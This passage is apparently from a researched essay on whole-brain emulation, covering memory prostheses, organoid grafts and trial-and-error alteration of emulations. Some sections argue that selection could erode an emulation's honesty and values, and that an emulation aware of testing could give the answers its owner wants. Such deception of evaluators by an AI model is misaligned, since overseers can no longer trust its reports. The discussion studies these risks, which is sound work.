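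In many of these operations, surgeons cut the hemisphere's connections but leave it in place with its blood supply. The hemisphere is then a large part of a brain running alone, much as in Hanson's example. Electrical recordings from such hemispheres show slow waves like those of deep sleep, even while the patient is awake. Disease may contribute to these waves, but they suggest that even half a cortex won't work normally without signals from elsewhere.

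### A fitted replacement for a memory circuit

Researchers have had more success replacing a part with a model of the same part. The best example is in the hippocampus, which forms new memories. Signals there pass from an area called CA3 to one called CA1. A team from Wake Forest and the University of Southern California built a device that records neurons in CA3, predicts how CA1 should respond, and stimulates CA1 with the predicted pattern.

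The model for each CA1 neuron adds three quantities: the effect of the recorded spikes from CA3, the after-effect of the neuron's own recent spikes, and random noise. The model neuron fires when their sum reaches a threshold. Researchers fit the model's parameters to recordings from the individual brain, without needing a theory of what the spikes mean.

The team first tested the device on rats. In each trial, a rat pressed whichever of two levers appeared, waited, and then had to press the other one. *Memory Prosthesis*, a review of such devices, describes a test on rats whose connection from CA3 to CA1 had been chemically damaged. These rats chose correctly less than 50% of the time without the device, no better than guessing, and more than 90% of the time with it.

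The device also helped healthy rats. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues, 2013), nine trained rats remembered better when the stimulation came as they pressed the first lever. The same stimulation three seconds later had no significant effect, and patterns from a model with scrambled numbers made some rats worse. The benefit therefore depended on the pattern and timing of the stimulation.

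In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), Hampson, Song and colleagues extended the method to people with epilepsy who already had electrodes implanted to locate their seizures. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports that short-term memory improved by 35 to 37% over baseline. According to a 2026 review, *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, stimulation patterns from the fitted model worked significantly better than random stimulation of the same strength and frequency.

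The 2018 model did not account for what a patient was trying to remember. In a follow-up with nearly the same title, *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tried to target that content. They recorded neural firing in 14 patients who were looking at pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. For each patient, they worked out the firing pattern for each category and removed whatever the patterns had in common. They then stimulated the hippocampus with these fixed patterns while the patients looked at more pictures, and later tested which pictures the patients recognised.

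Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, and more than a third of those changes were for the worse. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, memory changed in 37.9% of combinations, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one. Roeder and colleagues say that the patterns they derived were not very accurate. Helping the hippocampus do what it already does seems much easier than writing in a chosen kind of content.

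None of the human trials replaced a hippocampus. The patients' own tissue was still there and partly working. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, which reports a later trial in people with a history of head impact or brain injury, says a true prosthesis would have to replace the output of the hippocampus and related regions.

The owner of an emulation could do this far more thoroughly, because they could record every signal that crosses the boundary instead of relying on a few electrodes. But the hippocampus is an unusually good place to try this. Anatomists had traced the path from CA3 to CA1 long before anyone built the device, so the team knew where to record and stimulate, and nobody has a comparable map of the pathways involved in music. A fitted replacement, like a simplified neuron, can also only do what the old part did, so it won't turn a poor musician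 into a good one.

### Borrowing signals from another rat

To gain a new skill, the owner would have to insert a part from somebody else. The nearest experiment used signals instead of tissue. Deadwyler and colleagues ran pairs of rats through the lever task in separate chambers. The "donor" was fully trained, while the "recipient" had learned to press the levers but had never had to remember its choice for more than about three seconds. Both rats saw the same lever at the same moment. When the donor's hippocampus produced a pattern that usually led to a correct choice, the equipment sent that pattern to the matching electrodes in the recipient. The recipient then had to wait 8, 12 or 16 seconds before choosing.

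All five recipients did significantly better with the donor's pattern than without it, though not as well as fully trained rats. One did about equally well with patterns from two donors, and those patterns looked very similar. Stimulation based on the recipients' own patterns didn't help, so the donors' training contributed to the improvement.

That contribution was small. The memory was of one of two levers, and the recipient had just pressed that lever itself, so the stimulation probably strengthened a memory that the recipient was already forming. The donor's knowledge of the task stayed in the donor's synapses. Hanson's remark about different languages might have led us to doubt that one brain could use another's signals at all. The experiment suggests that two brains can represent a very simple fact similarly enough for this to work, though a musician's sense of harmony is far more complex.

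### Human tissue in a young rat

Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022), in *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, grew small balls of human cortex from stem cells and grafted them into the brains of rats three to seven days old. They used rats that lack the immune cells needed to reject a graft. They put the grafts in the area that processes touch. Nerve fibres are still growing into that area at this age, so they could grow into the graft too.

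About two months later, brain scans showed the graft in 81% of 72 rats. The grafts grew ninefold in three months. Rat neurons formed working connections with the human ones, and human neurons sent fibres across much of the rat's brain. The researchers could identify some of the human neurons by their response to light, and about 54% of these fired more when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. They found no obvious problems with the rats' movement or memory.

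The researchers also tested whether the grafts could influence behaviour. They gave the human neurons a protein that made them fire under blue light, and rewarded the rats with water for licking while a blue light was on but not while a red one was. On the first day, the rats licked equally often under both. By day 15, eight out of nine had learned to lick more under the blue light. None of nine rats whose grafts lacked the protein did so.

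So a brain can learn to use signals from tissue that didn't grow there, even tissue from another species. But the graft came from a dish and had learned nothing, so it contributed no knowledge. The rat only had to learn that activity in the graft meant water. The tissue was also abnormal. It had no clear layers, lacked certain inhibitory cells, and fired in bursts of about half a second separated by about two seconds of silence.

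The recipient's age probably matters a great deal. Revah and colleagues note that most earlier grafts of human neurons went into adult rodents, which they think limited how well the tissue connected. *Brain organoids as models of extracellular vesicle–mediated human neural communication*, a review, describes how grafts of human midbrain tissue partly restored movement in mice with damage like that of Parkinson's disease. That damage deprives the brain of dopamine, so some of the recovery may have come simply from grafted cells releasing it, which requires less precise wiring than a learned skill would.

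### Could practice repair a bad fit?

Suppose an owner replaces Bob's music part with the one from Clara, a professional pianist. Bob's old part, P, turns an input x into an output P(x). To build a fitted equivalent, P′, the owner adjusts P′ until P′(x) is close to P(x) for the inputs that Bob's brain actually produces. The recordings contain the correct output, P(x), for each of these inputs.

Clara's part, Q, takes inputs in the form that Clara's brain uses. It needs one translator, A, for incoming signals and another, B, for outgoing ones, so that the whole computes B(Q(A(x))). If 1,000 fibres enter the part and 1,000 leave it, and each translator has a weight from every fibre on one side to every fibre on the other, the owner must set two million weights.

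The owner could train the translators to make B(Q(A(x))) match P(x), but if this worked perfectly, Bob would play as badly as before. The owner wants the output that Bob's brain would need in order to play like Clara, and no recording contains that. The arrangement would have to learn from practice, which gives much less information. A fitted replacement can learn from 1,000 correct values at every time step, while a practising pianist may get little more than a sense of whether each note sounded right. It might be best to train the translators to imitate Bob's old part at first, so that the signals roughly make sense, and then switch to practice before the translators learn to suppress what Clara's part does better.

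Bob's brain could learn the translation itself through its ordinary learning rules, as the rats did with their grafts. But if the synapses in Clara's part can also change freely, Bob's brain may overwrite her skill while learning to use it. If the owner freezes them, her skill is safe, but the part can't adjust to Bob's hands or form new musical memories.

The owner would also need to check whether Clara's part had helped. A second copy of Bob could receive the same part with its weights shuffled, and then practise for just as long. If both copies became equally good pianists, Bob's skill would have come from practice rather than from Clara's part. Brunton and colleagues' walking fly shows how easy it would be to credit the wrong source, since its skill came from a trained controller and not from the worm's wiring.

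An adult emulation would probably repair some kinds of misfit better than others. As when two brains are joined, signals closely tied to the outside world would be the easiest to learn, because the emulation could check them against that world. It would have much less to check against for a part that stores how a piece of music feels to Clara, and such a part may also depend on memories that remain in Clara.

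### Pieces before whole brains

Emulations of individual brain regions could come before a complete emulation, so people might not have to cut pieces out of a finished one. Some critics of emulation research argue that the pieces would almost certainly come first. Brain regions differ in how easy they are to reach, how complicated they are and how much computing they require, so for years researchers would be able to model some regions well and others hardly at all. The critics worry that AI developers would use these partial emulations long before anyone could emulate a person.

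The models built so far give this argument limited support. The mouse cortex that ran on the Fugaku supercomputer models some brain regions without the rest, but it was built for research and contains nothing that a mouse has learned. The hippocampal model is useful, but only when connected to a living brain that provides its input and interprets its output. Even for that use, a May 2026 review, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, calls memory devices "still largely exploratory".

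A partial emulation would be most useful if it could work without the missing regions. A model of the first stages of vision might do so, because its input comes from the eye and an engineer could train ordinary software to read its output. A patch of cortex that had learned nothing might also be useful if Smigrodzki is right that the cortex runs one general learning algorithm, because engineers could then give it whatever data they liked. But the emulation would have to include the slow chemical and structural changes by which neurons learn, which are among the hardest things to measure. A model with only the fast electrical signals might behave correctly for half a minute but retain nothing afterwards.

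If useful pieces did come first, Hanson's black-box assumption would be partly wrong from the start. Nobody can use a piece without knowing what input to give it and what its output means. The builders of the first whole emulation would already have labels for some of its regions and the signals between them, even if they couldn't explain how each region worked. They could replace those regions with fitted equivalents, and perhaps begin to exchange them.

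Researchers would also understand brain regions sooner once those regions ran on a computer. Smigrodzki, who spent several years looking for genes that wire up part of the brain, writes that it takes six months to a couple of years to alter a mouse and observe the effect. A programmer can change some code and see the first results in five minutes.

In *How Good 99% Brains?*, Hanson accepts that simulations will help people to understand parts of the brain as emulation gets closer. He doubts whether they will understand *all* the parts in time, which becomes less likely the more parts there are. He could be right even if partial emulations were common. A company might sell excellent models of the visual cortex and still not know which other regions of an emulation it would need to copy along with those for musical skill.

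## Changing an emulation by trial and error

An owner who can't find the parts of an emulation that handle music could still alter something, listen to the emulation play, and keep the alteration if the playing improved. Farmers improved cattle in much the same way for thousands of years, breeding from the cows that gave the most milk without knowing why those cows gave more.

The owner of an emulation could make a thousand copies, alter each one differently, give them all the same test, keep the copy with the highest score, and start again from that copy. Computer scientists call this an evolutionary algorithm. It has some advantages over breeding. A farmer has to wait years for a calf to grow up, and then can't be sure whether it gives more milk because of its parents or its feed. Copies of an emulation start out identical, so any difference in their scores comes from the alterations or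 from chance.

But breeding has an advantage too, because a calf's genes have already worked in two healthy parents. Calves therefore turn out, on average, about as well as their parents. An arbitrary change to a working brain is untested and will usually do harm.

### What the owner could alter

Simulated drugs are probably the safest place to start. Caffeine keeps people awake by blocking certain receptors in the brain. In an emulation, an engineer could leave out the caffeine and make the model receptors behave as if they were blocked. Millions of people have taken the real drug, so the engineer already knows roughly what the change will do.

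The simulated drug could also work better than the real one, because an emulation has no heart or liver to damage. The engineer could apply the drug to only one region of the brain, stop it instantly, and reset the receptors if they became tolerant. Some critics of *The Age of Em* expect almost every working emulation to be on a simulated drug like this.

But the engineer can alter only the features of the brain that the emulation simulates. If its owner has replaced detailed neurons with simple spiking ones to save computing power, there may be no receptors for a simulated drug to block. The engineer would have to try the drug on the detailed version and then fit new simple neurons to the result.

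*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a 2015 discussion thread about how easily people could alter emulations, lists changes beyond what drugs can do. Engineers could make any neuron fire at any moment, set how much transmitter it releases, and choose how many receptors it has, including patterns that never occur in a living brain. The thread suggests that control over receptors would do much to determine what an emulation finds pleasant.

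Engineers could also add neurons. In a living brain, as the thread points out, surgeons would have to supply the new tissue with blood and route its long fibres among the existing ones. An emulation needs no blood, and any neuron in it can connect to any other.

When adding neurons to an emulation, it is difficult to know what to connect them to. One cautious method would be to duplicate an existing neuron, give the duplicate the same inputs, and halve the strength of both neurons' outputs. If the original acted on its target with a weight of 0.6, each of the two would have a weight of 0.3, and the emulation would behave as before. Random noise at the synapses might then lead the two neurons to learn different things. Nobody knows whether the extra neurons would make the emulation cleverer.

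Purely random changes are the least promising. A human brain has more than 100 trillion synapses, so changing one would do almost nothing, while scrambling a large share of them would destroy memories. A search over a few hundred settings, such as the firing threshold of each type of cell, would be much easier, but it could find only the improvements that those settings allow.

Simple changes may not help much. If having more of some receptor made people cleverer without any drawback, most of us would probably have evolved it already. But some drawbacks don't apply to emulations, which don't have to be born through a narrow pelvis or find food to fuel a larger brain. An owner might do best to look for changes that evolution selected against for reasons like these.

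Bostrom (2017), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives mood as a possible example. Cheerfulness may have spread among our ancestors because it signaled good health and good standing in the group. If so, people may be more cheerful than is best for their work, and an employer might get more out of an anxious emulation that worried about making mistakes. Bostrom presents this as speculation, and he thinks it quite possible that joyful eagerness would be the most productive mood in most jobs. He argues that digital drugs or surgery would make mood easy to adjust, and that in a competitive economy the emulations' owners would adjust it.

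### Picking the best of a thousand

Suppose the alterations change an emulation's ability by −2 IQ points on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and their effects follow a normal distribution. Only about 23 of the 1,000 altered copies will then be better than the original. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so if the test always identifies the best copy, the average gain is −2 + 3.24 = 1.24 points.

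With an imperfect test, the copy that scores highest is often not the best one. If test scores have a correlation of r with true ability, the expected change in the top scorer's ability is −2 + 3.24r. When r is 0.5, the expected change is −0.38, so the owner would on average end up with a slightly less able emulation.

| Correlation between score and ability | Best of 100 copies | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
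|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +2.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.0 | +0.6 | +1.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Making more copies helps only slowly. With a correlation of 0.5, the owner would need about 18,500 copies just to break even.

The owner might not notice this small decline, because the winner's score can look like a large improvement. Suppose the test is right on average but luck strongly affects the scores. If the correlation between score and ability is 0.5, scores vary twice as much as ability does, so the winner scores −2 + (2 × 3.24), or about 4.5 points more than the original would on average.

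Testing again would expose much of this luck. If every copy took four tests instead of one, and luck on each was independent, the correlation would rise to about 0.76 and the winner would gain about 0.4 points. The owner could save money by retesting only the highest scorers, alongside an unaltered copy. But more tests won't help if they all reward the wrong thing, such as skill at guessing what an examiner wants. Four tests would then favour copies with that skill more reliably than one.

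Testing needn't take long. If the emulations run at a thousand times human speed, a test that lasts 100 hours for them takes six minutes. With a perfect test, 12 rounds would raise ability by about 15 IQ points, one standard deviation in humans, in a little over an hour. But the owner would have to pay for 1.2 million hours of experienced time, the amount 600 people work in a year.

This assumes that every round offers the same range of changes as the first, which is unlikely because the easiest improvements would run out and the emulation would move further from a design known to work.

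### What a hundred hours would miss

An alteration might sharpen an emulation's attention for a month but leave it exhausted after a year. As with cheaper emulations, only a long test would reveal this. A ten-year test would use nearly 900 times as much computing as a 100-hour one, so the owner would probably reserve it for a few finalists. Small risks also add up over many rounds. If each kept alteration has a 5% chance of causing some late harm, the chance of at least one such harm after 20 rounds is 64%. The owner would then have to work out which alteration or combination of alterations was responsible.

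Traits that nobody tests can get worse from the first round. Suppose each alteration also changes an emulation's honesty by −2 points on average, and that its effects on honesty and ability are unrelated. An owner who chooses copies by ability then favors neither the more honest copies nor the less honest ones. After twelve rounds, ability would have risen by 15 points while honesty fell by 24.

Dog breeders made a similar mistake when they selected for flat faces and produced dogs that struggle to breathe, although the breeders could at least hear that something was wrong.

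The owner could add honesty to the test, but progress would slow sharply. Suppose the alterations change each of k unrelated traits by −2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the owner picks the copy with the best total. The winner's expected change in each trait is −2 + 3.24/√k. Even with a perfect test, that is a gain of 0.3 points per trait for two traits, but a loss of 0.1 points per trait for three.

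So the average effect of an alteration matters more than the number of copies. If alterations did no harm on average, the formula would be 3.24/√k, which is positive for any number of traits. This is a reason to prefer changes with a track record, such as simulated drugs, to random ones.

Alterations may also interact. Two changes that make neurons a little more excitable might each help alone but cause seizures together. A thousand alterations can form 499,500 pairs, and testing every pair for 100 hours would take about 50 million hours of experienced time. The owner avoids some of this testing by adding one alteration per round, because each new alteration is then tested together with those already kept. But this method rejects alterations that would help only in combination with each other.

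### Would the emulation still want the same things?

Some writers on AI risk have argued that owners could use evolutionary algorithms to make emulations much more intelligent, and that this would probably change the emulations' values. They reason that nobody understands brains well enough to select for intelligence alone. If improvements in intelligence come with unpredictable changes in what the emulation cares about, the owner will keep both.

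The argument allows for a good outcome, in which the altered emulations become intelligent enough to work out how to improve themselves without changing their values any further. Whether this happens in time depends on how much their values change in each round and how many rounds it takes. The owner could leave a long gap between rounds to give each generation time to look for a safer method. Or the owner could stop after a few rounds and set the slightly cleverer emulations to work on other problems, such as how to design a safe AI. Both plans require everyone else with the technology to show the same restraint, so those who make this argument would prefer emulation to have a single owner or be strictly regulated.

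They also disagree with their critics about how bad a partial change in values would be. They argue that an emulation starts with human values, so a small change might leave it with values that are still mostly human. One critic replied that human values include cruelty and a desire for power as well as compassion, so an emulation that lost only its compassion could be worse than a mind with no human values at all. They answered that the result depends on the kind of change. If an emulation comes to care a little less about one goal and a little more about another, it may still be able to satisfy both, because most pairs of goals don't directly conflict. If it stops caring about one goal altogether, it has no reason to protect that goal.

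This answer is only partly reassuring, because nobody knows whether an alteration to a brain is more likely to adjust a value or delete one. There is also some evidence that crude changes can have large effects, since drugs and tumours can already alter people's personalities.

Values are also harder to test than ability. An emulation might treat its colleagues well but behave very differently once it has power over them. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* argues that using emulations to forecast what a person will do has a similar problem, because the number of situations to try grows so quickly that even tens of thousands of runs would reveal only part of the answer. For example, 20 circumstances that can each be present or absent make more than a million combinations. An emulation that knew it was being tested and wanted its owner to keep it would also have a reason to give the answers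 the owner hoped for.

One proposed safeguard resembles Shulman's idea of having earlier versions of an emulation check later ones. A panel of unaltered colleagues watches the first few emulations to receive each enhancement. Any that seem corrupted get no further enhancements and are kept out of important decisions. But if each panel consisted of the previous generation, it might overlook a loss of 2 points of honesty twelve times in a row. The owner could reduce this risk by including archived copies of the original on each panel.

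All this assumes that owners want to preserve an emulation's values, and many may not. According to the same 2015 thread, a boss would alter workers to make them produce more and concentrate better. Critics of *The Age of Em* worry most about control over an emulation's sense of reward, because whoever controlled it could make a worker care only about the task at hand. Employers might also weaken an emulation's capacity for love because it takes up time. Bostrom thinks competition could push emulations away from their human form through a long series of such changes.

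Selection could change the values that are common among emulations even if nobody altered a synapse. Shulman argues that competition between groups of related copies would favour groups whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He thinks such groups would be more capable and better coordinated than others, and so could pose a greater risk of overriding human values.

Hanson is less concerned about values in general. He has argued that people should care mainly whether future robots share with them a law that keeps the peace and allows trade. On this view, an emulation with strange desires would be no more of a problem than a foreigner with strange tastes. But respect for the law is also a product of the brain, and alterations could unintentionally weaken it.

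### How much improvement is there to find?

The calculation assumed that useful alterations exist, but they may be very rare. In *Upgrading*, an old mailing list post about how quickly different systems could improve, Yudkowsky agrees with a correspondent that systems without internal simplicity would improve more slowly, though still exponentially. He adds that documentation also matters, especially of the interfaces between parts, because it lets engineers design new parts even when they can't understand the old ones, but an opaque emulation comes with no such documentation.

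According to Peter McCluskey's 2016 review of *The Age of Em*, Hanson allows for fairly quick tweaks that at most double an emulation's IQ before returns diminish. Hanson expects it to be quite a while before anyone can dramatically redesign emulations, and he thinks the earlier tweaks would only slightly affect his analysis. McCluskey finds Hanson's reasons somewhat plausible but doubts they will convince many sceptics. He considers the assumption that emulations will stay opaque for so long one of the book's most uncertain.

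"At most doubling" still allows a very large gain. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If they followed a normal distribution all the way up, fewer than one person in 70 billion would score 200. The comparison is loose, because IQ scores rank people against each other, so a score of 200 doesn't mean twice as much intelligence. But if tweaks could do anything like this, they would produce emulations more able than any human who has ever lived.

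On the earlier assumptions, an owner could add 100 points in 81 rounds, or about eight hours. Hanson presumably thinks the owner would run out of useful alterations long before running out of time. By one account of a conversation with him, he wasn't very confident that evolutionary algorithms would fail to raise intelligence significantly, but he didn't expect the result to transform the emulations' society.

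His opponents point out that brains are robust. Some people function well after losing a hemisphere, and electrical stimulation can improve performance at some narrow tasks. If brains tolerate this much interference, the average alteration may do less harm than pessimists expect.

Others reply that evolution made brains robust only against problems that animals face, such as injury and old age. No animal ever had to cope with a sudden change to every receptor of one type throughout its cortex. Robustness might also hinder improvement, since a brain that compensates for damage may compensate for a helpful change too. People who drink coffee every day get used to it for a similar reason.

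The strongest reply to Hanson is that trial and error could be profitable even if it rarely worked. In his scenario there may be a million copies of one good worker. An alteration that made each of them 1% more productive would add 10,000 hours of work every hour. Testing 1,000 copies for 100 hours each would use 100,000 hours, which the alteration would make up in ten hours. An owner could afford to fail hundreds of times for each success.

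This shows that owners would search very hard, though they might not find much. Money buys more copies and longer tests, but the table shows that extra copies help only slowly when most alterations do harm. Longer tests help more because they raise the correlation between score and ability. Owners would probably gain most by learning which kinds of alteration are least harmful on average. This would make the search less blind, and they could start with the results of a few million failed experiments.

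McCluskey also suggests that somebody might tweak an emulated bonobo until it was more intelligent than humans. He thinks this would require only small changes to Hanson's assumptions about how far tweaks can alter brains like ours. An emulated ape would need much more improvement than an emulated human, and the resulting mind would have values that had never been human.

### The copies that fail

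In the example, 977 out of every 1,000 altered copies are worse than the original, and the owner discards 999. Losing two IQ points is a minor harm, but the worst real alterations would probably do far more damage than a normal distribution predicts. Some copies might wake up terrified, in pain or unable to think.

If an emulation of a person is itself a person, each of these copies is probably one too. The original could agree to the experiment before the copying, as Hanson suggested for companies trying to cut costs, and every copy would remember having agreed. But an altered copy might no longer agree. It might also be content with being two points less intelligent, and object to being ended for ranking 400th on a test.

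Laws that recognised such objections could make the search far more expensive. If an owner had to keep every altered copy running for 50 years, each would use more than 4,000 times as much computing as the 100-hour test. Owners might offer to store rejected copies instead of erasing them, since storage is cheap, but a court would have to decide whether indefinite storage is much better than death.

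They could also do more of the early tests on partial brain models or emulated animals instead of people. A model of a single brain region would be enough to show whether a change to its receptors causes seizures. An emulated mouse could reveal severe harm to memory or sleep, but it couldn't show whether a change makes a person less honest.

Moral limits on experiments might have perverse effects. Regulators would probably be especially reluctant to allow experiments that change what emulations want, because these look like brainwashing. Owners might then learn to make emulations more intelligent well before they learned to keep the emulations' values stable. Strict rules in one country could also give the lead to less scrupulous teams elsewhere. But without rules, owners could harm very large numbers of people.

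The work would also attract unusual volunteers. The first scans will probably destroy the original brain, so the people who agree to them may be exceptionally tolerant of risk. Those who then allow experiments on thousands of their copies must also accept that most will end up damaged. Such people may be less cautious than average about changes to their own values, and every later generation of emulations would descend from them.

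## Building a new mind from scratch

An emulation altered by trial and error is still a copy of somebody, with that person's memories, opinions and native language, no matter how much its owner changes it. Owners of many emulations might instead want a generic mind that could learn as a human does but had no particular person's history, or they might want to write a new mind themselves.

### Dozens of programs without their source code

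Object code leaves out the names and comments in source code. A line of source code might read "interest = balance × rate", perhaps with a comment explaining why the bank calculates interest that way. A compiler, the program that translates source code for the computer, turns this line into instructions to fetch the numbers at two memory addresses, multiply them, and store the result at a third, which is all the computer needs.

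Hanson compares extracting a generic mind from emulations to deriving one general program from dozens of old financial ones. This would be hard without names or comments in the code. Although the programs all do similar jobs, their instructions may be completely different. One may add interest every day while another looks up the yearly total in a table, and both get the same answer to the penny. If one program also rounds down every night, that could be a mistake, a workaround for a fault in an old computer, or a legal requirement. Whoever writes the general program has to decide whether to keep the rounding, and the reason for it is not in the object code.

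Salamon shares Hanson's view of the brain, saying in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, that it looks a lot like spaghetti code.

Smigrodzki argued that brains organise themselves from a few principles. If he was right, an engineer would have to find only those principles, because generic hardware and a person's experience would supply the rest. He also pointed out that emulations would be minor variations on one plan, whereas software comes in many languages and structures. By the time anyone had emulations, he expected the sciences that describe the brain to be far more advanced.

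The common plan helps, because an engineer could compare a hundred emulations and set aside whatever differs between them. But some of what remained would be learned rather than innate, since nearly every adult has learned to walk, talk and recognise faces. The comparison could also miss an innate ability that develops a little differently in each brain. Smigrodzki's point about the sciences is weaker here, because if those sciences had advanced that far, the emulations would no longer be opaque.

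Hanson replied that programs which learn from data would be just as hard to untangle. An old program for statistical analysis, for example, might contain ten lines of mathematics and several thousand that deal with missing entries, rounding errors and badly formatted files. The ten lines are the principle, but they would fail on real data without the rest. Hanson said nobody knows whether the brain's principles would work without a lot of similar detail.

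In *How Good 99% Brains?* he summed up his general view as "Content matters more than architecture." He thinks human minds are so capable because they contain a great many useful things, not because of one powerful idea that a clever researcher might discover.

### Why old software is hard to make young again

Hanson also asked Smigrodzki whether he believed in software rot, the tendency of programs to become harder to change as people modify them. Programmers try to reverse it by refactoring, or reorganising a program without changing what it does. Hanson said this is very hard and has only limited success.

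The trouble comes from dependencies between parts. Suppose that changing one part of a program has a 10% chance of forcing a change in each part that depends on it, and that those changes can force others in the same way. If every part has five dependents, a programmer who changes one part will end up changing two on average. With nine dependents, the average is ten parts. With more than ten dependents, the changes may spread through much of the program. Each new feature tends to add dependencies, so a program can be easy to modify for years and then become almost impossible to modify.

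Scalable Path's 2025 summary of a podcast with Hanson, *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, reports his estimate that very few software systems last 40 or 50 years without a complete rewrite. His hosts suggested replacing an old system piece by piece until nothing old remains. He agreed that this works but thought it only delayed the decay.

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire has objected that much of the internet runs on old, heavily modified software. The Linux operating system began as a tool for one kind of personal computer and now runs on phones and servers. Lemire thinks it has become far more flexible with age. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson answers by distinguishing a system's content, which programmers can change without changing the rest, from its architecture, which they can't. He argues that Linux has lasted because its architecture happened to suit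 a stable problem. Programmers can add content to such a system for decades, but each addition makes the architecture harder to change.

To make a generic mind from an adult emulation, an engineer would have to remove forty years of experience and keep the ability to learn. This might be possible if memories and skills are stored separately from the structures that do the learning. But if learning has altered those structures, the engineer can't simply delete the results. Setting every synapse to zero would remove the person's memories, but also whatever innate wiring a baby needs to start learning.

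Brains may not decay as software does. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson himself says that what people learn over a lifetime seems to rot slowly, since they become less mentally flexible, but he sees little evidence of rot in the older, evolved systems they learn with. In *Can you think of exceptions?*, a comment thread about software rot, one commenter doubts that even what people learn rots. He argues that human brains improve for decades while taking on task after task, and decline when their cells age, as muscles and livers do. He thinks hand-written software rots because a half-changed program usually doesn't run, whereas a neural network still works after each small adjustment. A sceptic replied that artificial networks had not yet dealt with systems as complex as those in which rot is a problem.

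Emulations could help settle this, because their owners could leave out cell ageing. If an emulation still became inflexible after two hundred years of experience, its learning would be the likely cause. Hanson guessed in *The Age of Em* that something like this would happen after a few centuries of experience, and that owners would then replace old emulations with new scans of young people.

Human populations stay young in a similar way. Parents produce new brains from a recipe that hardly changes between generations, rather than turning old brains into young ones. An engineer who wanted a generic mind might therefore do better to look for the recipe than to strip down an adult mind.

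### How long the recipe is

Smigrodzki's claim about a few principles is partly about size, so it can be tested against the human genome, which has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so recording it takes two bits, and recording the whole genome takes about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

An adult brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Measurements in rats suggest that a synapse can have about 26 distinguishable strengths, which take about 4.7 bits to record. Recording the strengths of all the synapses would therefore take 470 trillion bits, or about 59 terabytes, which is about 76,000 times as much information as the genome holds. Recording which of 86 billion neurons each synapse leads to could take another 36 bits per synapse and raise the total to about 500 terabytes, although an engineer could predict much of this wiring from the neurons' positions.

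The genome has only one bit for every 16,000 synapses, so it can't specify them individually. Smigrodzki is right that the recipe for a brain is much smaller than the finished brain. In an earlier message, he compared the brain to AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go. He expected a description of AlphaGo's learning algorithm to be many times shorter than a description of the program after it had played millions of games.

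Learning need not have supplied all the rest. To fill 59 terabytes from experience by the age of 20, a brain would have to store about 750,000 bits every second, awake or asleep. Much of the detail is probably redundant or arose by chance as the brain grew. A generic mind wouldn't need the memories or those particular chance details.

The genome is much shorter than a description of a brain, but it could still contain a great many principles. Its 775 megabytes would fill about 1,500 novels if written as text. Most of the genome may do little, and the parts that code for proteins take up only 8 to 16 megabytes, but other DNA controls when and where cells use those parts. Hanson had told Smigrodzki that even 100 megabytes of tangled object code could take a very long time to work out, and the genome is about eight times that size.

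Smigrodzki replied that the part that matters for intelligence is far smaller. He agreed with another list member that much less than 9 megabytes separates a human's intelligence from a chimpanzee's. That upper limit is about the size of all the letters that differ between the two genomes, roughly 1.2% of them. He guessed that the change might take as little as 9 kilobytes, or about five pages of text.

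He didn't derive this figure of nine kilobytes. Even if it is right, it would only be the size of an edit to a chimpanzee. Anybody starting from scratch would also need everything the edit leaves unchanged, just as a small update to a word processor is useless without the word processor.

### Short recipes that are hard to read or run

An engineer also couldn't find a short recipe by trying every possibility, because there are 2^72,000 possible 9-kilobyte files, a number with more than 21,000 digits. The engineer would have to learn the recipe from genomes or brains, and short recipes can be very hard to understand.

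Byrnes gives some extreme examples in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. One comes from Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers. A machine with five internal states can be described in about 44 bits, less than a six-letter word takes in a text file. There are about 17 trillion such machines, and when Byrnes wrote, nobody knew exactly which ones eventually stop. An online collaboration settled the question in 2024, decades after mathematicians began working on it. The longest run of any machine that stops is 47,176,870 steps.

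Another of his examples is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in 1996 by trial and error on a chip whose connections software can rearrange. The circuit could distinguish two tones using only 37 logic gates, which seems too few for the task. It exploited physical effects that engineers normally try to avoid, such as electromagnetic coupling between components. The same arrangement behaved differently on other chips of the same type.

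A complete list of Thompson's gates and their connections would therefore not have been enough to reproduce the circuit's behavior. Anyone who wanted to copy it would also have needed the chip, or a very good model of the chip's physics.

The genome has the same limitation. A fertilised egg already contains the molecules that read DNA and build proteins from it. The proteins fold according to the laws of physics. Dividing cells respond to chemicals from their neighbours, and the mother's body supplies food and hormones. None of this is in the genome's 775 megabytes. An engineer who wanted to grow a brain from a genome inside a computer would have to simulate all of it through months of development. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, tracking proteins in an adult brain takes 100 million times as much computing as tracking only its spikes.

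Hanson has a theory of why the brain would be especially hard to read. He argues in *How Does Brain Code Differ?* that human programmers have plenty of memory, so they usually write a new function in a blank file, keep it fairly separate from everything else, and put only limited effort into organising the whole. Evolution could not do this, because a brain's hardware and software are the same tissue, and extra tissue needs space and energy. Instead, evolution had to keep adapting existing parts to do more jobs. He thinks this made the brain better integrated and more general than human software, but less modular.

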